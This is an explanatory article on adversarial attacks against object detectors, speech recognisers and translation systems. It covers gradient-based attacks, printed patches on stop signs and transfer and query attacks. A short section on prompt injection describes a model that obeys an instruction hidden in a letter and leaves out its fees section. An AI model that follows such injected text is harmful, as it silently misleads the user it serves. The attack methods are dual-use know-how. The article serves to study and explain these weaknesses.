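# Object detection, speech recognition and machine translation: how adversarial inputs make them fail, and what the failures cost

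## What the three tasks do and how they fail

Computers now carry out object detection, speech recognition and machine translation mostly with deep neural networks. An object detector takes an image and reports which objects are in it and where. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. A machine translation system turns text in one language into text in another. All three are used in ordinary products and can fail, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a person has chosen an input that makes them fail.

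A deep neural network (DNN) is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers. A list of numbers goes in, such as the colour values of every pixel, and another list comes out, such as a score for every possible label. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, write the work of layer $k$ as

$$h_k = \phi_k(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

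Here $h_{k-1}$ is the list that the previous layer produced, $W_k$ is a table of weights, $b_k$ is a list of offsets, and $\phi_k$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi_k$, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.3, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, which passes through unchanged. If the second input rises to 0.9, the sum is −0.2 and the unit outputs zero. A large network chains millions or billions of such sums.

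A training algorithm sets the network's weights by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. The trained network can be very accurate on inputs that resemble the examples. But it contains no rule that a person could read to predict its output on other inputs, and this causes most of the problems with DNNs.

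Research papers on the reliability of DNNs tend to open with a list of successes, which often includes these three tasks. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) credits DNNs with significant gains in accuracy on all three. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also lists them, then immediately discusses attacks that might confuse autonomous vehicles or secretly give commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) opens with nearly the same list.

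Mentioning these tasks is reasonable motivation for a paper, since readers know and use them, but it is weak evidence that the paper's results apply to them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested their method on MNIST, a collection of very small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as ship and deer. In both, the network picks only one label per image. The 2017 survey also deals mainly with image classification. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes and a translation system outputs a whole sentence, so a finding about single labels needs to be tested again on these systems before it is applied to them.

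### From an image to a list of boxes

A colour photograph of a street, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, reaches an object detection network as 921,600 numbers, three for each pixel. The network should return a list of objects, but the length of the list isn't known in advance because a street may hold two objects or forty. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard form of the output as a set of $K$ predictions, each with a class, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a confidence score. A network that outputs just four numbers can describe only one box (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Most detectors therefore produce far more candidate boxes than any scene needs and then discard most of them.

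In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first marks areas that might contain an object of any kind. Duplicate removal cuts these proposals from thousands to hundreds, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and a second stage then assigns each remaining area a class and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. YOLO (You Only Look Once) lays a coarse grid over the image, and each cell outputs a fixed number of boxes with classes and confidence scores in one pass through the network. SSD, also a one-stage detector, does the same at several resolutions, so that coarse layers detect large objects and fine layers detect small ones. Many of these detectors start from anchor boxes, which are preset tall, wide and square shapes, and output only a correction to each. One-stage detectors run faster but, according to *Introduction to Computer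 Vision*, have historically been somewhat less accurate, though the gap has narrowed considerably.

In YOLO the confidence score of a box is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It measures how well a predicted box fits the true box around an object. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and together cover 150, so their IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. If the second box is also shifted down by 5, the IoU falls to 25/175, or 0.14. A new image has no true box to compare with, so the network estimates the fit, which it learned to do from training images on which people had drawn the boxes.

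Two filters then reduce the candidates to the final list. The first is a confidence threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) uses 0.5, which it calls common practice, while *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) searches for the best value on a separate set of images. The second is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates. In the version described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), it removes the less confident of two boxes that overlap by more than a set IoU. Some newer models don't need this second filter. According to *Generalization vs. Specialization*, SAM3, which outlines objects that match a description, produces a single consolidated outline per concept.

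Suppose a street scene contains a stop sign and a cyclist. The detector proposes three boxes on the sign, with confidence scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.40, one on the cyclist at 0.53, and one on a litter bin, mislabelled "person", at 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 removes the boxes scoring 0.40 and 0.22. Non-maximum suppression removes the 0.84 box because it almost completely overlaps the 0.91 box. The final list correctly contains the sign and the cyclist. If glare or a pattern on the cyclist's jacket lowers the cyclist's score from 0.53 to 0.49, the cyclist disappears from the list, with no indication that a box was removed. If a change raises the litter bin's score above 0.5, the detector reports a person who is not there.

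A score at the 0.5 confidence threshold does not necessarily mean an even chance of being right. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, warns that DNNs tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training data. The network computes the score itself, so an unfamiliar scene can distort it along with the network's other outputs.

Researchers count a detector's box as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box is above some limit, often 0.5. The two shifted boxes above, with an IoU of 0.33, would fail that test, although a driver would probably be content to know roughly where the pedestrian was. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and its mean over the classes (mAP)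 is the figure usually reported. It weights all objects of a class equally. A detector that finds 95 of 100 pedestrians has a recall of 0.95 whether the five it missed were far away or stepping off the kerb in front of the car.

Driverless taxis are the most visible place where such errors could matter. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That figure does not show how often the cars' detectors err, and the cars also use sensors other than cameras. Driver assistance is in far more vehicles. Mobileye, which makes camera-based systems for carmakers, says that more than 230 million vehicles were built with its EyeQ technology through 2025, in the company profile on The Motley Fool's *NASDAQ:MBLY (Mobileye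 Global Inc.)* page. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) argues that errors by deep neural networks can have a bigger impact in highly automated cars, which rely on them more, and that older safety standards focus on cars that a human still drives.

### From sound to words

A microphone turns speech into a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 readings a second, so the command "Turn the heating off now", which lasts about two seconds, becomes about 32,000 numbers. Software cuts these into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each frame's energy at each frequency. This turns the command into a strip of about 200 frames, which a DNN can process much as it would an image.

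For each frame, the network outputs probabilities over a set of characters or tokens (short pieces of words). Neighbouring frames mostly fall within the same sound, so the raw output contains many repeats. One widely used method, connectionist temporal classification, adds a blank symbol, then merges repeats before deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, the frames "o o – n n" become "on". To produce "off", the network must place a blank between the two f's, as in "o f – f", because "o f f" would become "of". The recogniser also compares whole sequences when choosing the final text, so it can choose a likely phrase over one that matches the audio slightly better.

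Other recognisers use an encoder to summarise the audio and a decoder to write the text one token at a time, as in machine translation. They tend to produce more natural sentences, but they can also keep producing them when the audio contains only noise or silence. Fluent text that the input does not support is usually called hallucination.

The standard score is the word error rate. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words that separate the transcript from a correct one, and divides by the number of words in the correct one:

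$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a recogniser writes "Turn the heating on now" for the command above, it reverses the command, but only one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20 percent. A transcript that drops the "now" also scores 20 percent and does no harm. The rate counts word errors regardless of how much they change the meaning. The problem is worse in long recordings, where a ten-word sentence that nobody spoke adds only one percentage point to the error rate for a thousand-word conversation.

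Speech recognition is now used on a large scale in medicine. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot listens to patient visits and drafts clinical notes, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems increase use of Microsoft ambient AI* explains. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported 28 million patient encounters for the quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, and said it was on pace for more than 100 million in the calendar year. These are the company's own figures, and they measure use, with no word error rate given. In 2021, *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* could still class smart speakers and translation engines as consumer applications, separate from systems on which human life might depend. A recogniser that helps to write medical records does not fit easily into the consumer category.

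### From one language to another

A translation network cannot process text directly, so software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The encoder, the first half of the network, then turns each token into a new list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, the German sentence "Sie dürfen dieses Medikament nicht mit Milch einnehmen" means "You must not take this medicine with milk". In a good system, the numbers for "einnehmen" (take) will reflect the "nicht" (not) a few words before it.

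The decoder then produces the English one token at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the encoded source and the English so far, and the system adds a likely one to the output. In symbols, for a source text $x$ and a translation made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

After "You must", both "not" and "take" are plausible next words. If the decoder gives "take" the higher probability, it builds the rest of the sentence on that word and produces "You must take this medicine with milk". Many systems keep several partial translations and choose among them at the end, which helps when an early mistake leads to clumsy English. It helps less here because the wrong sentence is good English, and a reader who knows no German has no reason to doubt it.

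The best-known score for translations, BLEU, compares the output with a human reference. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. For the translation that lost its "not", the shares are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4. Their geometric mean is 0.71, and the deduction for the one missing word lowers the score to 0.61, or 61 on the usual scale of 100, which is high. A clumsy but correct version, "Do not have this drug with milk", scores zero on the plain form of BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

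The comparison is slightly unfair to BLEU, whose designers meant it for whole test sets, where such accidents partly average out. But a good average doesn't ensure that the one sentence the patient reads is correct. Newer metrics such as COMET use neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and they handle paraphrase much better. They still reduce quality to a single number, though, and one reversed instruction among a few hundred good sentences can leave that number almost unchanged.

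Published volumes are far larger for translation than for the other two tasks. Yao (2026), a vice president at Google, writes in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that people translate around one trillion words a month across Google's translation and search tools, and that more than a billion users ask for translation help. Google doesn't publish an error rate with these figures, but even a hypothetical rate of one wrong word in a million would mean about a million wrong words a month.

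### General models that do all three

The pipelines above use a separate network for each task, as many products still do. But a single general model that accepts text, images and audio can now transcribe a recording, translate the transcript and list the objects in a photograph, with box coordinates written as ordinary text. Google Translate, for example, began in 2006 with statistical methods, moved to neural networks in 2016 and, according to Yao, now uses Google's general Gemini models, including versions that take in and produce speech directly.

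The same scores apply to general models, since an IoU or a word error rate depends only on the output. But general models can fail in more ways. They receive instructions in the same form as data, so a sentence in a document, a voice in the background or a sign in a photograph can work as a command. This is called prompt injection, and the older single-purpose networks had no real equivalent because they had no instructions to override. A speech-to-speech system also need not produce an intermediate transcript, which removes one place where a person could have noticed a mistake.

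### Accident and attack

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a network's behavior as erroneous if, on a legitimate input, its top-scoring answer differs from the one a human would give. This definition works well for recognizing a traffic light but less well for translation, where two competent people will write different sentences and neither is wrong. Researchers who study translation failures therefore have to specify which differences they count as failures.

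An accidental failure is a wrong output that nobody tried to cause. These failures commonly come from differences between training and use, such as a new kind of object in the scene (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). *DeepRepair* (2020) also lists weather and blur, and notes that even an abundant training set can never cover all real-world variation.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make the model fail, usually one that a person still perceives correctly. The perturbation is the change made to the ordinary input. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, stress how small it can be. For images, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use the customary limit, under which no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Text can't be changed by such fine degrees, so the perturbation may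 be a couple of typing errors. In one case reproduced in the 2018 survey, two misspelt words changed a network's classification of a medical record from positive to negative. A patch, which is a printed pattern on a sign or a shirt, can be conspicuous as long as people take it for decoration. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output ("on" for "off") and untargeted if any error will do.

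The same weakness can cause accidents and be exploited by attackers. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* makes this point about driving, where limitations such as poor robustness create both safety and security risks, and analyzing only one kind of risk misses some failures. A test on ordinary inputs estimates how often the model errs when nobody interferes, so 99 percent accuracy is useful information about accidents. An attacker, however, chooses the input. Even if only one input in billions is harmful, its rarity offers no protection if the attacker can find and deliver it.

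Whether an attacker can find an adversarial input depends a good deal on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker must work from the model's outputs, or build the input on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Outsiders rarely have the parameters of a commercial product, but the research leans towards white-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 29 attacks on machine vision, 20 of them white-box. It classes 14 of the 29 as physical attacks, which manipulate real-world signals such as road signs rather than pixel values in a file, but for four of those 14 it lists only a driving simulator or a game engine as the test environment. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce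 the output the attacker wanted, therefore means little without the test conditions.

Access and test conditions concern only the model level, which is the network's own output. The system level is what the whole product does with that output. Li and colleagues emphasise that errors spread through the system and grow: a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action. That can happen, but products also contain parts that compensate for errors. A car receives many images a second, so it may detect in one image what it missed in the one before, or another sensor may detect a cyclist the camera missed.

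Medical scribes show both tendencies. The software arranges the conversation into the sections of a clinical note and filters out small talk, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, so a misheard word may be dropped or may be recorded as a finding. The doctor then reviews the draft before it enters the record, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. How many errors the doctor catches depends on how well they remember the visit and how plausible the errors look. Nobody does a similar review when a traveller uses a phone to translate a foreign menu or when a heating system switches itself on.

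A successful attack on a research model shows only what that model outputs. An attack on a commercial product also tests the safeguards around the model, though usually in one version that the company may since have changed. Harm that occurred without an attacker shows that an error got past every check in place, but it doesn't show how much worse someone could have made the harm on purpose.

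## How an adversarial input is found

An attacker can find an adversarial input by keeping a network's weights fixed and adjusting the input to increase the network's error. Training uses the same calculation, but keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most attacks on object detectors, speech recognisers and translation systems are versions of this search. They differ in what the attacker may change, what counts as success and how much the attacker knows about the model. Prompt injection instead relies on a model's tendency to follow instructions.

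### The search as a formula

The measure of error is the loss, written $L$. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

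$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the ordinary input, $y$ the right output, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the perturbation. The set $S$ contains every perturbation the attacker may use, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. This formula describes an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong output $y'$ and looks for the perturbation in $S$ that makes $L(\theta, x + \delta, y')$ as small as possible.

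The size limit is meant to ensure that a person still perceives the input correctly, but it does so only roughly. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than $\epsilon$, although nobody would notice. A patch needs a different set of allowed changes, which permits any colours but only inside a small area.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and posed the problem slightly differently. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that gives a chosen label $l$:

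$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

It is hard to compute the smallest perturbation that makes a network give an image a chosen label, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label. This method produced an adversarial version of every image tested. The paper also compared the perturbations for handwritten digits with random noise about sixteen times as large. The network correctly classified about half of the noisy digits, even though they were hardly readable, but none of the adversarial ones.

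### Why small changes add up

A simple linear model shows why the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1.0.

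If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical net change is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. If the model switches its answer when the score moves by 0.5, the chosen perturbation easily changes the answer, while random noise of the same size almost never does.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the worst-case change as $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $m$ is the average size of a weight, and no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. For the 921,600 numbers in a 640 by 480 colour photograph, with weights of equal size, the worst direction would be 960 times as effective as a typical random one. A product that copes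 well with noisy images may therefore still be easy to attack.

### Following the gradient

A deep neural network isn't a single weighted sum, but very close to any given input its loss behaves roughly like one. The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is a list with one number per input that gives the change in the loss when that input rises slightly. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the whole list in about the time of one training step. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then takes a single step:

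$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attacker changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down depending only on the sign of its entry in the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that any pixel value that would go past black or white is cut off at that limit. In one test on MNIST digits, the method made a deep neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The allowed change was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits easily.

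The slope at the starting point becomes a poor guide as the input moves away from it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent in its basic form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. On 50,000 photographs, repeated steps caused more classification errors than a single step for most of the perturbation sizes tested, and made finer changes to the images.

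Mądry and colleagues started this method from random points within the allowed range, and their version became the standard test. A search like this could get stuck on a weak perturbation, so they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but accept that isolated, much more damaging inputs could exist. A failed search is therefore evidence that an input is hard to attack, but doesn't prove that it is safe. They also used the method to train more resistant networks.

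### Boxes, sounds and sentences

An attacker who targets a detector has to deal with thousands of scores. For example, a stop sign may have two overlapping candidate boxes, scored 0.91 and 0.84. If the attacker pushes only the 0.91 box below the confidence threshold, non-maximum suppression no longer removes the other box as a duplicate, and the detector still reports the sign. To hide an object, the attacker must therefore push every good box on it below the threshold, whereas raising a single box above the threshold is enough to make a false object appear.

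Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked all the boxes together. For each box, they subtracted the score of a wrong class from the score of the right class. They then added up these differences and used gradients to lower the total. In two-stage detectors, the perturbation also changes which regions the first stage proposes, so boxes can appear that the attack never covered. Xie and colleagues therefore relaxed the duplicate removal while computing the attack, which raised the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Any new box was then likely to lie close to one they had already attacked.

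On one version of Faster R-CNN, the attack lowered the mean average precision (mAP) from 72.1 to 3.4 percent. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the same perturbations, the detector scored 72.0 percent. Shuffling did not change the size of the perturbations, so the damage came almost entirely from their original arrangement.

An attacker usually wants a speech recogniser to output a whole target transcript, so every part of the audio has to contribute the right characters in the right order. Unlikely sentences are harder to produce if the recogniser compares whole phrases. The attacker has some freedom because the recogniser merges repeats and deletes blanks, so many sequences of frame outputs give the same text. Connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all these sequences. The negative logarithm of the sum is a loss for the complete transcript, and the attacker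 can compute its gradient with respect to the waveform. Carlini and Wagner set up their 2018 audio attack this way.

An attacker searches through replacement words because a word can't be changed by one percent. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each with 20 plausible substitutes, and the attacker replaces three. That gives 960,000 possible sentences. A greedy search tries every single replacement, keeps the most damaging one and repeats this twice. It takes only 540 trials but can miss replacements that work only in combination. Gradients can still indicate which words matter most and which substitutes are worth trying.

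The limit on the perturbation is also harder to define for text. If a substitution changes "must not" to "must", the source sentence means something else, and the new translation may be correct. A fair test has to show that the source sentence kept its meaning, which often requires human readers.

### Surviving the camera and the room

A perturbation reaches the network unchanged in a file, but printing and photographing it can alter it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by photographing printed adversarial images with a phone. The attack that worked best on files reduced a classifier's accuracy on them to 1 percent. On photographs of the same images, accuracy was 60 percent, compared with 71 percent on photographs of unaltered images. The cruder one-step attack worked much better on photographs, where accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 80 percent for the unaltered images. They suggest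 that the printer and camera more easily destroy the finer changes made by the first attack.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the physical conditions in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

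Each $t$ is one simulated view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, drawn from a chosen range $T$. The first term rewards the wrong label $y'$, averaged over all these views, so a perturbation that works from only one angle raises it only slightly. The second term penalises visible difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step the software draws a new batch of views, computes the gradient through all of them and adjusts the input.

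To test the method on solid objects, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. A baseball altered to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. These results show that a physical object can fool a known model from many angles. Making an attack work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change.

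Printing may be the biggest obstacle to attacks that rely on subtle changes to a physical image. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed perturbations computed only on image files, and the classifier labelled photographs of the prints correctly. When the attack computed its loss from the classifier's predictions on photographed prints, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These perturbations worked poorly when fed in as files, so an attack's success in one setting does not reliably predict its success in the other.

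The same principle works for sound. Software can add background noise and the echoes of many simulated rooms before the audio enters the recogniser. The attacker keeps a perturbation that works across all these conditions.

### Attacking a model with secret weights

An attacker without a commercial model's weights can't compute its gradient, but can build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer. This is much weaker than a direct attack, though larger perturbations help. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network every time caused only 5.9 percent errors on the second, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise. When they made the perturbations somewhat larger, the second network erred on 43 percent of the images, compared with 2.7 percent for noise of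 that size.

Attackers can also optimise one perturbation against several substitute models, so that it relies less on the details of any one. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used to optimise it. SSD's mAP was 32.1 percent with the patch, compared with 56.9 percent with a plain grey patch and 52.1 percent with a white one. The plain patches control for the effect of covering part of the object, which any patch does.

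A fall in mean average precision (mAP) can overstate the danger, because a badly fitting box around a pedestrian can still make a car brake. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attack as successful only if no box overlaps the pedestrian. By this measure, their patches succeeded up to 52 percent of the time on detectors they had not used to find the patches.

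The other option is to query the target repeatedly. If a service returns a confidence score, the attacker can submit two slightly different inputs and use the change in score to estimate the slope in that direction. Testing each number in a 640 by 480 photograph separately would take nearly a million queries for one step, so practical methods change many numbers at once in random combinations. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that gives the wrong label and move it gradually towards the ordinary input, keeping only the moves that preserve the error. Cao and colleagues note that query attacks are costly and easily raise alarms. An operator can limit queries, but this doesn't stop an attack prepared entirely on another model.

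### Instructions hidden in the data

Prompt injection can work without any of these calculations. Developers train general models to follow instructions, but the models have no fully reliable way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can therefore write an ordinary sentence addressed to the model.

Suppose a tenant uses a language model to translate a letter, and the letter contains an instruction to the translator to leave out the section on fees. A correct translation includes both the instruction and the fees. If the model obeys the instruction, it omits the fees, and the tenant may never know the letter mentioned them. This failure differs from an ordinary adversarial example, in which the network gets the content wrong, because the model has processed the words accurately but treated them as a command.

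The injected text doesn't have to be small or hard to notice, and the attacker can improve it by trying different wordings. With an open model, the attacker can also use gradients to search for a string of tokens, often meaningless to people, that makes the model more likely to comply. Making a network less sensitive to tiny changes in pixels or sound does little against a plain sentence that the network reads correctly.

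### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers know how to find adversarial examples but disagree about why accurate networks have them. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small artificial models, not from speech or translation.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in scattered "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, even though there is one near almost every ordinary input. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this could not easily explain transfer, because nothing would cause separately trained networks to have the same pockets. They found that errors filled wide, continuous ranges along the gradient direction. They argued that networks behave too much like the linear score in the worked example, and that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a DNN and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial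 digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time.

A network of rectified linear units consists of many linear pieces joined together. The strict form of the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the pieces between them. The two lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. A looser version of the explanation may still be true, because a function with many small bends can still rise steadily, and the one-step attack does work.

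Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks learn patterns in images that predict the label well, and so improve accuracy, but are fragile and meaningless to people. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real these patterns are, since the experiments extracted them from networks trained on labelled images and they may be useful only to networks trained in that way.

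Gorton and Lewis (2025) give a more recent explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. Normally few features are active at once, and the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the small effects add up inside the network as they did in the linear example. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker activates each by 0.02, the target's activation rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0.

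According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), neural networks commonly represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. The image classifier ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis tested the effect of overlap on small models that represented 100 features with 20 units. More overlap generally made the models easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, they could measure overlap only indirectly and couldn't change it, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability it causes there. If it is the main cause, making a network more robust by reducing overlap would also reduce the number of features it can represent.

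The last two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its fragile features. The network would then have fewer features to store, so they would overlap less. In his experiments, the dropped features overlapped with others more than the features the network kept. However, he describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

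## Object detectors that miss, invent or mislabel things

Most attacks on object detectors move a box's score across the confidence threshold. A hiding attack lowers the score of every accurate box around a real object below the threshold, so the detector misses the object. An appearing attack raises the score of a false box above the threshold, so the detector reports an object that isn't there. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes its class.

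YOLO's confidence score shows how these failures differ. The score is the class probability multiplied by the objectness, which doesn't depend on the class. Suppose a box on a stop sign has an objectness of 0.95 and a probability of 0.95 for "stop sign". Its score is 0.90, well above a threshold of 0.5. If a pattern on the sign lowers the objectness to 0.5, the score drops to 0.475 and the detector misses the sign, although "stop sign" is still by far the most likely class. If the pattern instead leaves the objectness alone and raises the probability of "sports ball" to 0.9, the detector reports a sports ball with a score of 0.86. On a bare wall, a pattern that produces an objectness of 0.8 and a probability of 0.8 for "person" makes the detector report a person with a score of 0.64.

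An attack meant to change an object's label can also hide the object by accident. If the pattern splits the class probability evenly between "stop sign" and "sports ball", neither score reaches the 0.5 threshold and the detector reports nothing. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN give the attacker another way to hide an object, because their second stage can classify a region as background and drop it.

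### Three experiments with printed patterns

The best-known altered stop sign was used to test a classifier, which labels a picture that already shows the sign and doesn't have to find the sign in a street, as a detector does. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave it the wrong label they had chosen in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

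Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that this difference mattered. Standard YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected the altered signs. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing each picture for the classifier had removed most of the variation in distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and can't place it very precisely, so it is likely to disrupt the pattern. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, perturbed stop signs to attack YOLO itself. The researchers printed the signs, simulated a car driving past, and reported that the physical attacks failed.

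Lu and colleagues had qualified their title with "currently", and the following year Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended the sticker method to YOLO v2. They hid a stop sign from the detector by covering it with a poster of an altered stop sign or by adding stickers to it. In laboratory video, YOLO missed the sign in over 85 percent of frames. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5 percent of frames with the poster and 63.5 percent with the stickers. The same perturbations also worked against Faster R-CNN.

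These results refute the claim that detectors are safe from printed patterns, but success was measured on each video frame separately. The poster failed to fool YOLO in more than a quarter of the outdoor frames, and a product that combines frames may need only a few of those to recognize the object.

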